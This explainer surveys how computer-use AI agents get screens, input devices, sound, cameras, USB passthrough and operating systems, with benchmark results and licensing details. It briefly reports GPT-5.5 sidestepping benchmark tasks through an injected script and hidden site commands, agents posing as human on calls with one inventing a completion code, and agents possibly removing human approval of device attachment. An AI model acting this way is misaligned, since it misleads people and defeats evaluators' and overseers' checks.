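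Some tools create simulated keyboards and mice through a kernel interface called /dev/uinput, which is a complication in Linux containers because a container shares the host's kernel. According to the documentation of Eternego, a small agent project, screenshots work entirely within its container, but the user has to pass the host's /dev/uinput into it for input. The simulated keyboard then belongs to the host's kernel, so if the host has a desktop, the agent might be able to type there too. Tools such as xdotool avoid this by sending events to the virtual display instead.

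A hypervisor can simulate a keyboard and a pointing device that look like hardware to the guest, and it can read the picture from the display adapter it simulates. macOS applies its Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions to programs, so they do not restrict these devices. *VMPal* (Barnes, 2026) describes a product for Macs that works this way and needs neither permission. The post is a paid advertisement, but other hypervisors have the same virtual devices. The pointing device is often a simulated drawing tablet, because a tablet reports a position on the screen. A mouse reports only movement, and how far the pointer then moves depends on the guest's settings.

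A program inside the guest can sometimes control a single window, which is an advantage over the hypervisor's devices, which act on the whole screen, usually with one pointer. Cua offers a driver that operates programs in the background without moving the user's pointer, where the program and operating system allow it. This is useful when a person and an agent share a desktop, but matters much less when the agent has its own machine.

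### Login screens, administrator prompts and start-up menus

Where input enters also determines which screens an agent can use. In the table, "yes" means the agent can see the screen and type into it, though the agent may still need a password.

| Screen | Software inside the guest | Hypervisor's virtual devices | Remote hardware on a physical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary windows | Yes, with permissions on macOS | Yes | Yes |
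| Login or lock screen | Only with a special system component | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator prompt | Depends on the system; Codex on macOS cannot | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up menu | No | Yes | Yes |

MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported in May that Codex can work on a locked Mac. This exception to the lock screen requires Codex to install an authorization plug-in, a component that takes part in macOS's own unlocking procedure. When an active task needs a program, the plug-in lets Codex unlock the Mac for a short time. Codex covers every display while it works and locks the Mac again if somebody touches the keyboard or pointer. It still cannot log in as an administrator or approve a security prompt.

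Windows also protects some screens from ordinary programs. Its User Account Control prompt asks for approval before a program gets administrator rights, and by default it appears on a separate desktop where other programs cannot click. Some hypervisors, including QEMU, offer VNC remote access to a virtual machine's whole screen from outside the machine, including the Windows login screen. AskUI, which sells software for controlling computers, says that RDP, another remote-access system, and VNC cannot automate the login screen, which is too broad for VNC. It also says that Ctrl+Alt+Del requires a kernel driver.

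Start-up menus appear before the guest's operating system loads, when no program inside it can run. An agent therefore needs the hypervisor's screen and keyboard to choose a different boot disk, enter a disk-encryption password or install an operating system by hand. Cloud desktop customers usually can't grant this access because the provider controls the hypervisor.

VMPal also lets an agent run commands as an administrator without a password or a User Account Control prompt, which a virtual keyboard alone would not allow. On a macOS guest, VMPal prompts for the administrator password when the first agent connects, so this ability probably comes from software inside the guest that has lasting administrator rights.

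For a physical computer, a device called a KVM over IP (keyboard, video and mouse over a network) takes the place of the hypervisor. It plugs into the computer's video output and a USB port. It sends the video signal over the network, and the computer recognises it as an ordinary USB keyboard and mouse. An agent can then use the start-up menu and login screen without any software installed on the machine. Many servers have equivalent hardware built in. The company testing the voice-memo app could use such a device to let an agent operate a real Mac mini from the moment it starts.

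### Screenshots and accessibility trees

An agent can read the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen made for assistive software, instead of a picture. For a voice-memo app, the tree might include a button named "Record", its position and whether it is enabled. The agent can often ask the operating system to press that button directly, without needing coordinates or scaling.

The tree is more reliable than a screenshot for exact text. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, the strongest agents lost points mainly by misreading the screen, and a tree with the correct cell values would have prevented some of those errors. But the tree contains only what the program's developer supplied. If the developer didn't label the recording button, the agent may find a button with no name.

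Alibaba's *RecreationWorld* (2026) has agents build copies of running applications, with 250 tasks across desktop systems, Android and the web. The grading programs read each copy's text and the state of its controls through accessibility interfaces or similar tools. They check layout, colours and anything drawn on a canvas from pictures, because the structured description doesn't include these. An agent testing the voice-memo app also needs both the structured description and pictures, since the accessibility tree shows that the button exists and is enabled but not that it is white on a white background.

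Murdza found accessibility interfaces worse on Linux, which many agents' machines run, than on macOS and Windows. The finding dates from the time of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, but it helps explain why agent developers came to rely on screenshots, which work with any program that draws on the screen.

But each screenshot adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens to a Claude model's input, according to Anthropic. After 100 screenshots, a harness that keeps them all sends 100,000 to 180,000 image tokens with every request. A tree uses fewer tokens for a simple window, but can become very long for a crowded one.

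### What an agent misses between screenshots

An agent sees the screen only when the harness takes a screenshot, not continuously as a person does. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* says to expect a simple browsing task to take 60 to 120 seconds and 15 to 40 turns, or about three to four seconds per turn. The time budget below fits that range, but its values are assumptions, although the half-second wait matches Anthropic's sample code.

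| Step in one turn | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Capture, shrink and send the screenshot | 0.3 s |
| Model reads it and chooses an action | 2.5 s |
| Harness injects the click | 0.1 s |
| Program reacts before the next screenshot | 0.5 s |
| Total | 3.4 s |

Suppose an error notice appears at a random moment and stays for two seconds. The chance that a screenshot catches it is 2 / 3.4, or 59%. Even then, the agent's click arrives 2.9 seconds after the screenshot, when the notice has gone. A notice that stays for five seconds will always appear in a screenshot, but the agent can click on it in time only if the screenshot falls within the first 2.1 seconds, which has a 62% chance.

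Batching actions saves time but lengthens the gaps between the agent's views of the screen. In the tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged nearly five tool calls per round with batching. The harness also paused for three seconds after every action, long enough for a short confirmation message to appear and disappear.

The OSWorld 2.0 paper uses the term "streaming interaction" for tasks in which the screen changes between the agent's observation and its action. Six of the 108 tasks have this feature. In one, the agent has to book a suite at a Paris hotel while a promotional window keeps moving around the page. The agent correctly identifies the window's close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. More reasoning makes this worse if it delays the click. The paper calls some such tasks "structurally impossible" for agents that work from screenshots.

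The scores don't entirely support such a strong claim. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six streaming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both did well above their completion rates on the whole benchmark, though six tasks are too few to rank the models reliably. Some successes also came from avoiding the difficulty. In a browser game where a dinosaur must jump over obstacles, GPT-5.5 inserted a script that read the screen's pixels and pressed the keys. In the hotel task, it found hidden commands in the website's code and used them to open the checkout page. But the paper's reviewers recorded that Opus 4.7 encountered the moving window and got past it, so at least that obstacle could be overcome.

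A practical remedy, suggested by the dinosaur script, is to run a small program on the agent's machine that checks the screen many times a second and reacts without waiting for the model. With OpenAI's recommended method, a model can write such a program itself. This works when the agent knows in advance what to look for, such as a red error box. The program would still miss an unexpected notice unless it saved every screen change for the model to inspect later. Reading the application's log file may be simpler.

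### Continuous video

Video would close the gaps, but uncompressed video needs more bandwidth than a gigabit network connection provides. A 1920 × 1080 picture has 2,073,600 pixels. At three bytes per pixel and 30 pictures a second, the video takes about 187 MB a second, and a gigabit connection carries at most 125 MB a second.

Compression solves the problem of transmitting the screen, because most of a desktop stays the same from one frame to the next. Murdza used the free program ffmpeg to stream a 1024 × 768 virtual display over the internet at 30 frames a second. The stream let a person watch the agent, while the model worked from screenshots. Cua's desktop images also include low-latency video.

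The model's input is a harder limit. If every frame used as many tokens as one of Anthropic's screenshots, 30 frames a second would add 30,000 to 54,000 tokens each second, and even one frame a second would add 60,000 to 108,000 a minute. A model designed for video could use far fewer by encoding only the changes between frames, but the standard computer-use tools aren't built for video. Anthropic's accepts only text and still images as results, and OpenAI's returns a screenshot after each group of actions.

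Still images also lose information about motion. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, agents had to reproduce an edited video from three raw clips. They extracted individual frames and could see which elements appeared, but not how long a transition lasted or how fast a title moved. RecreationWorld found a similar weakness when agents copied software. They reproduced the fixed structure of an interface more reliably than its interactions and calculated results, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed every programmatic test on only 2.8% of tasks. Screenshots don't fully explain these results, because interactive behaviour is also harder to program.

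Recordings can help train an agent even if it never receives live video once finished. The OSWorld 2.0 paper cites AgentTrek and VideoAgentTrek, two projects that turn tutorials into training examples for agents that use a screen. These examples can teach a model which menu to open next, but an agent that gets a new screenshot every three or four seconds will still click where a moving window used to be.

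## Which other devices are missing, and what can replace them?

With a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, an agent can press the recording button in the voice-memo app, but the tests also need a source of sound and, at the end, an iPhone connected by cable. Anthropic's code sandbox and AWS's cloud desktops have no tools for either. TenBox, an open-source program that runs each agent in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, has a virtual sound card and shared folders, but its feature list doesn't include a camera or a way to attach USB devices. Orgo rents out real iPhones alongside its desktops, but its *Computers for agents* page doesn't mention a microphone, camera or USB port.

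The best substitute depends on what a person uses the device for. A microphone, camera or scanner brings in information that a file can often supply instead. A game controller or pen transmits hand movements. An agent has no hand to move one, so software has to generate the signals.

The third column of the table is based on the four products above.

| Device | Work that needs it | On agents' machines | Substitute |
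|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers and microphone | Transcribing recordings, taking calls, testing audio software | Sound output on some, a microphone rarely | Virtual sound devices |
| Camera | Video calls, scanning codes, testing camera apps | No | Virtual camera that shows a file or a web page |
| Printer | Labels, letters, forms | No | PDF file, or a network printer if the job needs paper |
| Scanner | Paper records | No | A scan or photo that a person uploads |
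| USB storage | Files that arrive on a stick, making start-up disks | Uploads or shared folders instead | Disk image, or passthrough of the real drive |
| Phone on a cable | Testing apps, copying photos | Rarely | Phone simulator, rented phone or passthrough |
| Security key | Logging in to protected accounts, testing login pages | No | Simulated key for tests only |
| Game controller | Testing games | No | Simulated controller |
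| Pen and touch | Drawing, signing, testing tablet apps | Pointer position only | Simulated pen or touchscreen |
| Measuring instrument | Laboratory work, inspecting parts | No | The instrument's own software, over a network |

### Sound and video from software

A virtual sound device is software that the operating system lists beside real sound cards. On Linux, the sound manager PulseAudio can create one with a single command. To let an agent listen, the harness first creates a "null sink", an output with no loudspeaker behind it, and makes it the default. A browser or media player then plays into it as usual. PulseAudio offers a copy of this sound as an input. The harness records the copy and passes it to a speech-recognition model, which turns it into text for the agent. To let the agent speak, the harness plays a file or synthetic speech into a second virtual device, which the browser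 uses as its microphone.

This is enough for the voice-memo app's first test. Apple's iPhone simulator runs the app on a Mac and takes its sound from the Mac's input. The harness can play ten seconds of known speech into a virtual microphone while the agent presses the recording button, then compare the saved memo with the original. This test is easier to repeat than one with a person talking. BlackHole is a common virtual audio device for the Mac. OpenClaw uses it to route Chrome's sound when its agent joins a Google Meet call. Once BlackHole is installed, the Mac has to restart before the device appears.

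Sound also takes few tokens when a model receives it as text. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a listening system that records one channel at 16,000 samples a second, or about 115 MB an hour at two bytes per sample. Li and Shi estimate that a 3.5-second piece contains eight or nine words, so an hour of uninterrupted speech contains about 8,700. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, the transcript uses about as many tokens as ten screenshots. The system skips transcription when the sound is below a loudness threshold. It also overlaps each piece with the previous one, because most pieces start or end mid-sentence.

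A virtual camera works much like a virtual microphone. A driver registers a camera with the operating system and supplies its video from a file or another program. If an app needs to scan a QR code, the harness puts an image of the code into the feed. The usual Linux driver is a kernel module, so an agent in a container depends on the host to load it, as with simulated keyboards. Chrome can work without the driver, because a start-up option replaces the camera with a video file.

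Some programs reject these substitutes. A program can read a camera's name, and services that verify identity by video check for virtual cameras because a fraudster could use one to play a recording. Other programs require user interaction before the device turns on. In an older reply in *Adding a Voice Assistant to Zoom*, a Zoom employee explained that Zoom's web software could not turn on a microphone or camera, even a virtual one, without user interaction. An agent that controls a mouse can often click to turn the device on, but a script without mouse control cannot.

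A virtual device also reproduces only what somebody feeds into it. An agent can use one to test whether the voice-memo app saves sound correctly, but not whether a phone in a coat pocket picks up a voice across the room.

Apple's *Core HID* lets a Mac program emulate a connected controller or other input device. In macOS 27, developers can also design their own virtual devices for Linux guests. The host program and a driver in the guest exchange data through shared memory, following the Virtio standard. A company could use this to simulate an unusual instrument, but it would also have to write the guest's driver.

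### Passing a physical device to a virtual machine

When the agent needs the real device, the hypervisor can connect it to the guest. The host stops using the device, and the hypervisor relays the device's USB messages to a virtual port in the guest. The guest detects the device as if somebody had just plugged it in and loads its own driver. The host cannot use the device again until the guest releases it.

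Programs for Windows and Linux hosts have offered USB passthrough for years, and some Mac virtual-machine products built their own version. Parallels' *macOS 27 Golden Gate* (2026) mentions customers who connect label printers, GPS scanners and embroidery machines. But Apple's Virtualization framework, the toolkit many smaller Mac products use, had no public way to pass through USB hardware. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS virtualisation is leaping forward in Golden Gate* (2026) calls support for external storage and other peripherals one of the most requested features.

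Apple announced the feature, called Accessory Access, in June 2026 as part of macOS 27. It works with macOS and Linux guests, and nobody has to shut the guest down to attach a device. A session for developers, Apple's *Expand the capabilities of your Virtualization app*, goes through the process:

1. The developer of the virtual-machine app gives it a capability named "Claim USB Accessory". The app then tells macOS which devices interest it, by type, maker or model, or asks for all of them.
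2. Somebody plugs in a matching device, and an accessory icon appears in the host's menu bar.
3. A person opens the menu and attaches the device to the app.
4. macOS notifies the app, which connects the device to one of the guest's USB controllers.
5. The person can take the device back at any time, and the app has to cope with its sudden absence.

In Apple's demonstration, a USB drive appears on the host's desktop. When the presenter attaches it to the virtual Mac, the host unmounts the drive and the guest mounts it. After the presenter ejects the drive inside the guest and releases it through the menu, it returns to the host.

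Apple justifies the third step with the principle that people should have explicit control over which app gets which device. An agent confined to the guest cannot reach the host's menu bar, so it can use an attached drive but cannot attach one itself. In a small office, somebody can do this in a few seconds. In a data centre with hundreds of Macs, somebody would need remote access to every host's screen. An agent that controlled the host's screen might be able to choose the device itself, unless Apple blocks simulated clicks there, but that would remove the human control the menu is meant to provide.

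Apple silicon laptops may require another approval first. According to Logitech's *USB Accessory permission*, a new USB device connected to one of these laptops running macOS Ventura or later does not work until the user allows it in a prompt. The user can change this setting.

Developers also reported faults with the new feature. In *VZUSBPassthroughDevice Breaks macOS OTA Update Personalization*, a developer using the macOS 27 beta traced a failed host update to a USB-C accessory attached to a virtual machine. In *AAUSBAccessoryManager does not fire didconnect*, another developer could select a device in the menu, but the app never received the notification it needed in order to pass the device to the virtual machine.

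Accessory Access might let the voice-memo company connect an iPhone to an agent's virtual Mac. Apple demonstrated it only with a drive and refers developers to its documentation for the supported accessory types, so the company would need to check whether iPhones are included. Somebody also has to tap the iPhone and enter its passcode to trust the new computer. If the agent has a physical Mac mini, the iPhone can plug directly into it, but somebody still has to approve the connection on the phone.

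Security keys are harder, even when passthrough works perfectly. A security key is a small device that stores a secret for logging in. The website sends a random number, the key signs it with the secret, and the website checks the signature. Most keys sign only after somebody touches them. Passthrough carries the number and the signature, but a person has to provide the touch, which is required to stop software, including agents, from using the key by itself. Chrome's developer tools can simulate a key for testing a company's own login page. A simulated key won't open an existing account that uses a real key, because it lacks the real key's secret.

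### Devices on a network

A cloud desktop may be in another country, too far away to connect to a local device by USB cable, which is usually a few metres long. Many printers and laboratory instruments have their own network connection instead. For example, the agent's machine can send a document to a printer's network address, though somebody still has to load the paper and collect the printout.

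Other devices must be plugged into a helper computer, where a server program packs their USB messages into network traffic. A client program on the agent's machine unpacks the messages and creates a virtual USB port, where the device appears. HP's *Client SDK for macOS Developers' Guide* describes such a bridge for remote desktops, with a menu that lets users enable individual devices. Like Apple's system, the menu is designed for a person sitting at the device's end of the connection.

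USB devices need a fast, steady connection. Delays can interrupt sound or video, and if the network fails while the agent is writing to a drive, the drive disconnects as if someone had unplugged it. The client software can fail too. A user of the bridging program VirtualHere reported in *macOS Tahoe 26.4* that a MacBook could not open a shared USB drive because the program treated all 45 of its virtual ports as occupied, even just after a restart.

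It is often simpler to leave the device's driver on the helper computer and send only commands and results over the network. Android phones suit this method. *USB, ADB, and MTP* identifies three uses of an Android phone's USB connection: debugging apps, transferring files and attaching accessories such as game controllers. The debugging tool, ADB, also works over a network, so an agent in the cloud can use it to install an app on a phone in the office, tap the screen and fetch a screenshot.

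### An agent joins a video call

Suppose a company sends an agent to a weekly planning meeting on Google Meet to follow the discussion, answer questions and show a sales chart. The agent runs on a Linux virtual machine with no physical screen, microphone or camera, and it needs six data paths.

| What has to travel | Path |
|---|---|
| The other participants' speech | Call → browser → first virtual sound device → speech recognition → model |
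| The agent's answers | Model → speech synthesis → second virtual sound device → browser → call |
| Faces, names and slides | Call → browser → virtual display → screenshot → model |
| The agent's own picture | Image or animated face → virtual camera → browser → call |
| The sales chart | Document window → browser's screen sharing → call |
| Joining, muting and leaving | Model → virtual mouse and keyboard → browser |

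The browser needs a virtual display even if the agent never looks at it. The makers of meeto, a program that transcribes Meet calls, found that Google blocks guests whose browser runs without one. They recommend Xvfb, the same virtual display that agents use for screenshots.

The agent then has to get into the meeting. The software company Lens has its agent sign in as a separate participant, so the host must admit it. Some organisations admit only their own members. If a login page or permission prompt blocks OpenClaw, its Meet tool reports the problem and waits for the operator to deal with it in the browser.

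The two sound paths need separate virtual devices. If Chrome used the same device as both loudspeaker and microphone, it would send the participants' voices back into the call as an echo. Noqta's *Build an AI Voice Agent That Joins Google Meet Calls* uses PulseAudio on a rented server to carry sound between Chrome and a voice model.

The agent's answers will be slow if each stage waits for the one before. If speech recognition takes half a second, the model 2.5 seconds and speech synthesis another half second, the participants hear 3.5 seconds of silence after a question, long enough for somebody else to start talking. OpenClaw therefore offers a second mode, in which a real-time voice model answers directly. It also has a mode that only observes, which needs no virtual sound devices. OpenClaw doesn't automatically tell the other participants that an agent has joined in any of these modes,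 so the company has to obtain any consent itself.

The camera is optional. Lens's agent joins meetings without one and appears as a name and a still picture. Attendee, an open-source meeting bot, shows images through a virtual webcam. Recall.ai, which sells meeting bots, explains in *Send AI Agents to Meetings (Output Media)* that its bot can display a web page as its camera picture or as a shared screen. The sales chart could go on such a page, which would make a document window unnecessary.

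Services like these can handle several of the paths. LemonSlice sends the meeting's sound to the agent and returns an animated face with a matching voice. The sound arrives as one mixed stream, so the agent has to identify the speaker another way, perhaps from the name Meet highlights on screen. AWS's *Virtual Participant* works with five meeting services, including Zoom and Teams, and can attend a meeting without its user. The user can watch the bot's browser live.

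An agent on a video call also needs a way to hang up, which is the last path in the table and easy to forget. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) contains video calls between people and AI agents instructed to pose as human. The agents had a voice and a face but no working way to hang up. They mostly did their assigned tasks, but they often could not end the call. They announced that they were leaving and then went on saying goodbye. One told the participant not to hang up and invented a completion code for the study.

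### Tests with sound and meetings

Few studies test agents that have to hear and operate a computer at the same time. In the most informative one, Li and Shi built 100 browser tasks around sound, movement or both. The agents had to follow meetings, answer phone calls and fill in forms from spoken instructions, all with synthetic voices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38 tasks with ordinary screenshots and no sound. With a system that added transcripts, extra pictures from between the screenshots and the model's own running notes, it completed 82, then 78 and 76 in two repeat runs.

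The transcripts alone helped surprisingly little. On the 40 tasks involving podcasts, meetings, phone calls or interviews, the agent completed 15 with the extra pictures but no sound, and 18 with transcripts added. When the model also wrote a short note at each step on what was new on the screen, it completed 37. This gain is odd for podcasts, which offer little to see. Li and Shi's explanation is that writing the notes makes the model put what it perceives into words, and that the notes also help it later. Each setup was run only once, but the difference is too large to be chance. Most of the answers were only in the speech, so the agent needed the virtual sound device, but it made poor use of the sound until it took notes.

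Models that listen to live speech can struggle to use the screen. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 completed two of the 12 sound tasks it was given. It heard every name and figure correctly, according to its logs, but could not find the right form field in a screenshot. When Li and Shi gave it a text list of the page's buttons and fields, it completed 11. Li and Shi's system transcribes speech but not warning beeps or other sounds. It also made Claude worse at browser games because the extra processing slowed Claude's reactions.

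Sound can also distract a model. Henry, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGUI*, recorded people doing 709 tasks on Android phones and asked models to predict each next action from a screenshot, a video clip and the phone's sound. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got every step right in about a third of the tasks. On tasks that depended on sound or movement, removing the sound lowered its success rate from 33.2% to 28.7%, and removing the video lowered it to 16.0%. But removing the sound raised its success rate from 33.0% to 36.2% on tasks that a person could do from still pictures. The models saw the correct earlier actions at every step, so a live agent, whose mistakes affect later steps, would probably do worse.

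An agent may need only a transcript to understand a meeting. *Can AI agents understand spoken conversations about data visualizations in online meetings?* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 72 conversations about charts. The agent did best, at 96%, when it received only text.

Knowing when to speak is a separate skill from knowing what to say. *Speak for Me* (2026) scores it separately, with the lowest marks for ignoring a direct question or interrupting badly. In tests of *Jarvis* (2026), an agent that speaks up unprompted in group conversations, 18 of 23 participants found its contributions helpful. Fourteen thought it spoke about the right amount, five too much and four too little. People who already used voice assistants were much more willing to have it in their own meetings.

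### Tests on laboratory instruments

Agents have done more with real hardware in laboratories than in offices. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) studied agents running an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine probe. Most large comparisons still use simulations, because real instruments are expensive, scarce and easy to damage. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight instruments with on-screen controls and divided their operation into 96 steps. The best agent scored 0.814, compared with 0.924 for people. The agents were weaker at adjustments that depend on feedback, such as focusing a microscope, and at completing long procedures.

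Johnson and Abshire (2026), at the microscope maker Zeiss, connected agents to an X-ray microscope in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*. The agents called tools to move the sample, take pictures and calculate distances, rather than using the microscope's screen. Over 1,949 runs, nearly every setup passed the simple control tests, while most failed several of the long workflows. In successful runs on a real sample, a plastic cube about 29 mm wide, the agent centred and measured the cube, scanned it and counted the holes larger than 1 mm. Counting was the least reliable part because the agent wrote new code for it each time. The movements were more reliable because the tools did the calculations.

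In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder job of operating a scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope traces a surface with a needle, and the arrangement of atoms at the needle's tip determines whether the image is sharp. An operator reshapes the tip by pressing it into the sample or applying a voltage pulse, without knowing whether this will improve it. In one run, the first of two identical pulses split the tip into several points, and the second sharpened it.

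After some training by a human expert, agents restored a damaged tip twice without further help, in 71 and 116 minutes. An expert checked the final images. The second agent, which used Claude Opus 5, succeeded even though the motor that moves the needle over longer distances had jammed. Its instructions included a note about the jam. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini failed with the same instructions.

In other runs, the agents met problems they could not see or fix. The operator secretly bent one needle before loading it. The agent noticed strange spikes in the current and eventually stopped, but never worked out that the needle was bent. The human operator could not get a sharp image with it either. The bend is visible in an ordinary microscope photograph, which the agent did not have. When the motor first jammed, nobody had told the agent, and it assumed the needle had moved off the crystal onto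 the glue. A common remedy is to raise the motor voltage, but the researchers had disabled the agent's control of it for safety, so the operator had to raise it. The motor still barely moved the needle, but the agent eventually produced an image that passed the expert's check.

In another run, the agent spent 222 minutes searching for a clean patch of crystal and gave up. The operator turned the sample holder 120 degrees, which nobody can do through the microscope's software. With a fresh area to explore, the agent finished in 29 minutes.

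## Why does an agent need several operating systems, and what stands in the way?

Suppose the company behind the voice-memo app also sells a desktop version for Linux, Windows and macOS, and wants an agent to test each new release on all three. A release can work on Linux and fail on a Mac, because the systems handle sound, files and permissions differently. Linux is easy to supply, but Windows costs money, and Apple sets conditions on macOS that affect everyone who rents out Macs.

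### Why most agents get Linux

Most versions of Linux are free to copy, so a company can start a thousand Linux machines for ten minutes and then delete them without buying a licence. Linux also runs in a container on nearly any computer, though on a Windows PC or a Mac, Docker runs the container inside a small Linux virtual machine. Cua's *Cloud Windows Sandboxes GA + macOS Preview* calls Linux on Docker the only local option that works across platforms. With Cua's local tools, an agent that needs Windows has to run on a Windows PC, and one that needs macOS has to run on a Mac.

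Microsoft runs its own Researcher agent, which navigates websites for users, on Linux Cloud PCs, according to Topedia's *A new Pay-as-you-go meter for Windows 365 for Agents*.

Research on agents has the same bias. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 earlier benchmarks. Seven run on Linux and seven on websites, but only two run on macOS, one on Windows, one on Android and none on iPhones. Most published scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do on a Mac or a Windows PC.

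### Work that Linux excludes

Developers build iPhone and Mac apps with Xcode, which Apple licenses only for Apple computers running macOS. An agent on Linux can write the source code and send it to Xcode Cloud, Apple's build service, which compiles the app and runs automated tests. But the agent can't click through the finished app there.

Much business and engineering software, such as the CAD program SolidWorks, exists only for Windows. Neowin's *Microsoft announces a new version of Windows 365 Cloud PCs* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs an old company application. Marcussen (2026), in *Windows 365 for Agents*, reports that every organisation he works with has at least one system that will never get an API. Wine, a free compatibility layer, runs many Windows programs on Linux. It is less useful for testing, because a program that works under Wine may still fail on Windows.

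An agent can build an Android app on Linux and run it in an emulator, but for an iPhone app it needs a Mac and eventually an iPhone.

Some of these obstacles are technical and others are legal:

| System | Technical obstacle | Legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Few | Few |
| Windows | Needs a full virtual machine | Paid licences |
| macOS | Versions after 26 need Apple's own processors | Apple computers only, with limits on copies and rentals |
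| Android | Emulator is slow without hardware support | Few for the open-source system |
| iOS | Apple offers a simulator but no virtual iPhone | macOS licence forbids virtual copies of iOS on a Mac |

### What Apple's licence allows

Apple's *macOS Tahoe 26 软件许可协议*, the Chinese edition of its software licence, dated 11 July 2025, sets out the terms for macOS 26. Each version of macOS has its own licence, so a company that has moved to macOS 27 should check the same points in the macOS 27 licence.

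Apple's macOS licence forbids running macOS on a computer that Apple didn't make. On each Mac that already runs macOS, the owner may run up to two more copies in virtual machines, for four purposes: developing software, testing it during development, using macOS Server, and personal, non-commercial use. The licence for macOS Sierra, which came out in 2016, had the same clause.

Testing the voice-memo program clearly fits the second purpose, but using an agent to process a company's invoices inside a macOS guest fits none of the four. The company could instead let the agent work directly on the Mac, where the licence permits business use. However, that clause refers to individual people using the computer, and a lawyer would need to determine how it applies to an agent.

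Mac rentals must also last at least 24 hours in a row, and the customer must be the only one to use and control both the software and the computer. The customer may use the Mac only for what Apple calls permitted developer services, which include writing, building and automatically testing software. A cloud company could therefore rent a Mac to the voice-memo company for its tests, but the clause doesn't seem to cover an agent designing slides in Keynote on a rented Mac.

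These conditions rule out two ways cloud companies usually lower their prices: charging by the minute for a short job and dividing one powerful computer among many customers. MacStadium's *CIO Survey* sums up the ban on dividing a machine as "One customer to one machine." MacStadium rents out whole Macs, so it benefits when the ban keeps out rivals who would divide them, but its reading matches the licence. The provider may deliver the Mac as a single virtual machine, which makes it easier to reset afterwards, but may not sell the remaining capacity to another customer.

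The 24-hour minimum matters most to customers with short jobs. If a Mac costs p dollars an hour and the job takes h hours, with h below 24, the customer pays 24p in total, or 24p / h for each hour of work. For a 20-minute test, that is 72 times the advertised hourly rate.

The licence also allows only one device at a time to control a Mac's graphical session remotely, though others may watch. If the agent's harness connects from another computer, a supervisor who wants to take over the mouse has to disconnect the harness first.

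Until recently, much of this was a legal matter, because Apple made macOS for Intel processors and people could get it to run on ordinary PCs. According to the encyclopedia article *macOS Tahoe*, version 26 is the last that works on Intel. Later versions need Apple's own processors, which ordinary servers don't have.

Cua had planned to rent out physical Macs for agents, but it closed its whole cloud service on 18 October 2026. It now directs those customers to downloadable software.

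### Setting up a Mac guest without a person

Until macOS 27, somebody usually had to click through Apple's Setup Assistant after installing macOS in a virtual machine, just as on a new Mac. This takes a few minutes, which is a nuisance if every test needs a new virtual machine.

In macOS 27, the app that runs the virtual machine can supply the answers in advance. Apple says the app provides a full name, username and password, and can also turn on automatic login and remote login through SSH, a standard way to run commands on another computer. When the guest first starts, Setup Assistant reads these details and creates the account. In Apple's demonstration, the presenter accepts the details in one dialog, and the guest then opens on the new account's desktop. The options work only on a guest that has no user yet, and macOS ignores them on later starts.

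An agent can use SSH to get a command line and automatic login to get a desktop it can screenshot. But the options Apple describes don't include the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. A company can grant these once by hand in a master copy of the virtual machine and then clone it, or avoid needing them by using the hypervisor's virtual devices.

Clones also need less disk space in macOS 27. Cua puts a master copy of macOS at 30 GB, and with an ordinary disk file, each clone takes up that space again. DiskImageKit, a new toolkit in macOS 27, lets several guests share one read-only disk file while each keeps its own changes in a separate layer. Deleting that layer gives the next test a clean system. Each guest still needs its own copy of a few other files, such as the one a virtual Mac uses as auxiliary storage, and Apple warns that stacking many layers slows the disk down.

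### Windows licences and rented Windows PCs

Windows runs in a virtual machine on ordinary servers, so the obstacles are mostly cost and administration. A company that runs its own Windows virtual machines normally needs a licence for each. For short tests, it can use Windows Sandbox, a temporary desktop that comes with Windows Pro. Cua points out that this desktop resets at every restart, which suits testing an installer but not a job that continues the next day.

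The alternative is to rent a Cloud PC through Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents, which lends agents machines from a shared pool. The Cloud PCs are virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and companies group the pools by team or type of work, according to Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows*. Sharing saves money when agents work at different times. If 50 agents each need a machine for one hour, spread evenly over a ten-hour day, five Cloud PCs are enough.

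In the United States, Microsoft charges $0.40 an hour for agents to use a Cloud PC. It adds up the time agents spend on tasks within each hour and rounds the total up to the next full hour. Three 20-minute tests cost $0.40 if they run in the same hour and $1.20 if they run in three separate hours. For another $5 a month per machine, a Cloud PC stays ready for immediate use, which is worth paying when a person is waiting for the agent.

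Besides the hourly price, Marcussen lists a licence for Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, another for Agent 365, its service for managing agents, and a billing arrangement. New customers pay in Copilot Credits, a common unit for Microsoft's AI services, under a spending policy that an administrator sets. If no policy covers the agent's account, the agent cannot take a machine from the pool, and Marcussen warns that this looks like a broken agent. A company that moves an existing pool to Copilot Credits cannot move it back.

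A rented Windows PC also solves only half the problem if the old program needs a server in the company's own building. In November, Microsoft released a preview that lets agents reach such servers. Marcussen explains that the agent needs a network route and permission:

1. Software on the Cloud PC sends the program's traffic to a connector, a small program that the company installs in its own data centre.
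2. The agent signs in with an account that has no password and doesn't exist in the company's local staff directory.
3. Microsoft's login service issues a digital ticket that lists the local groups to which the agent belongs.
4. The company's server reads the ticket and applies its existing access rules.

The old program and the server's rules stay as they are, which is useful when people are afraid to change them. But the company has to set up three Microsoft products to use the feature, which is still in preview.

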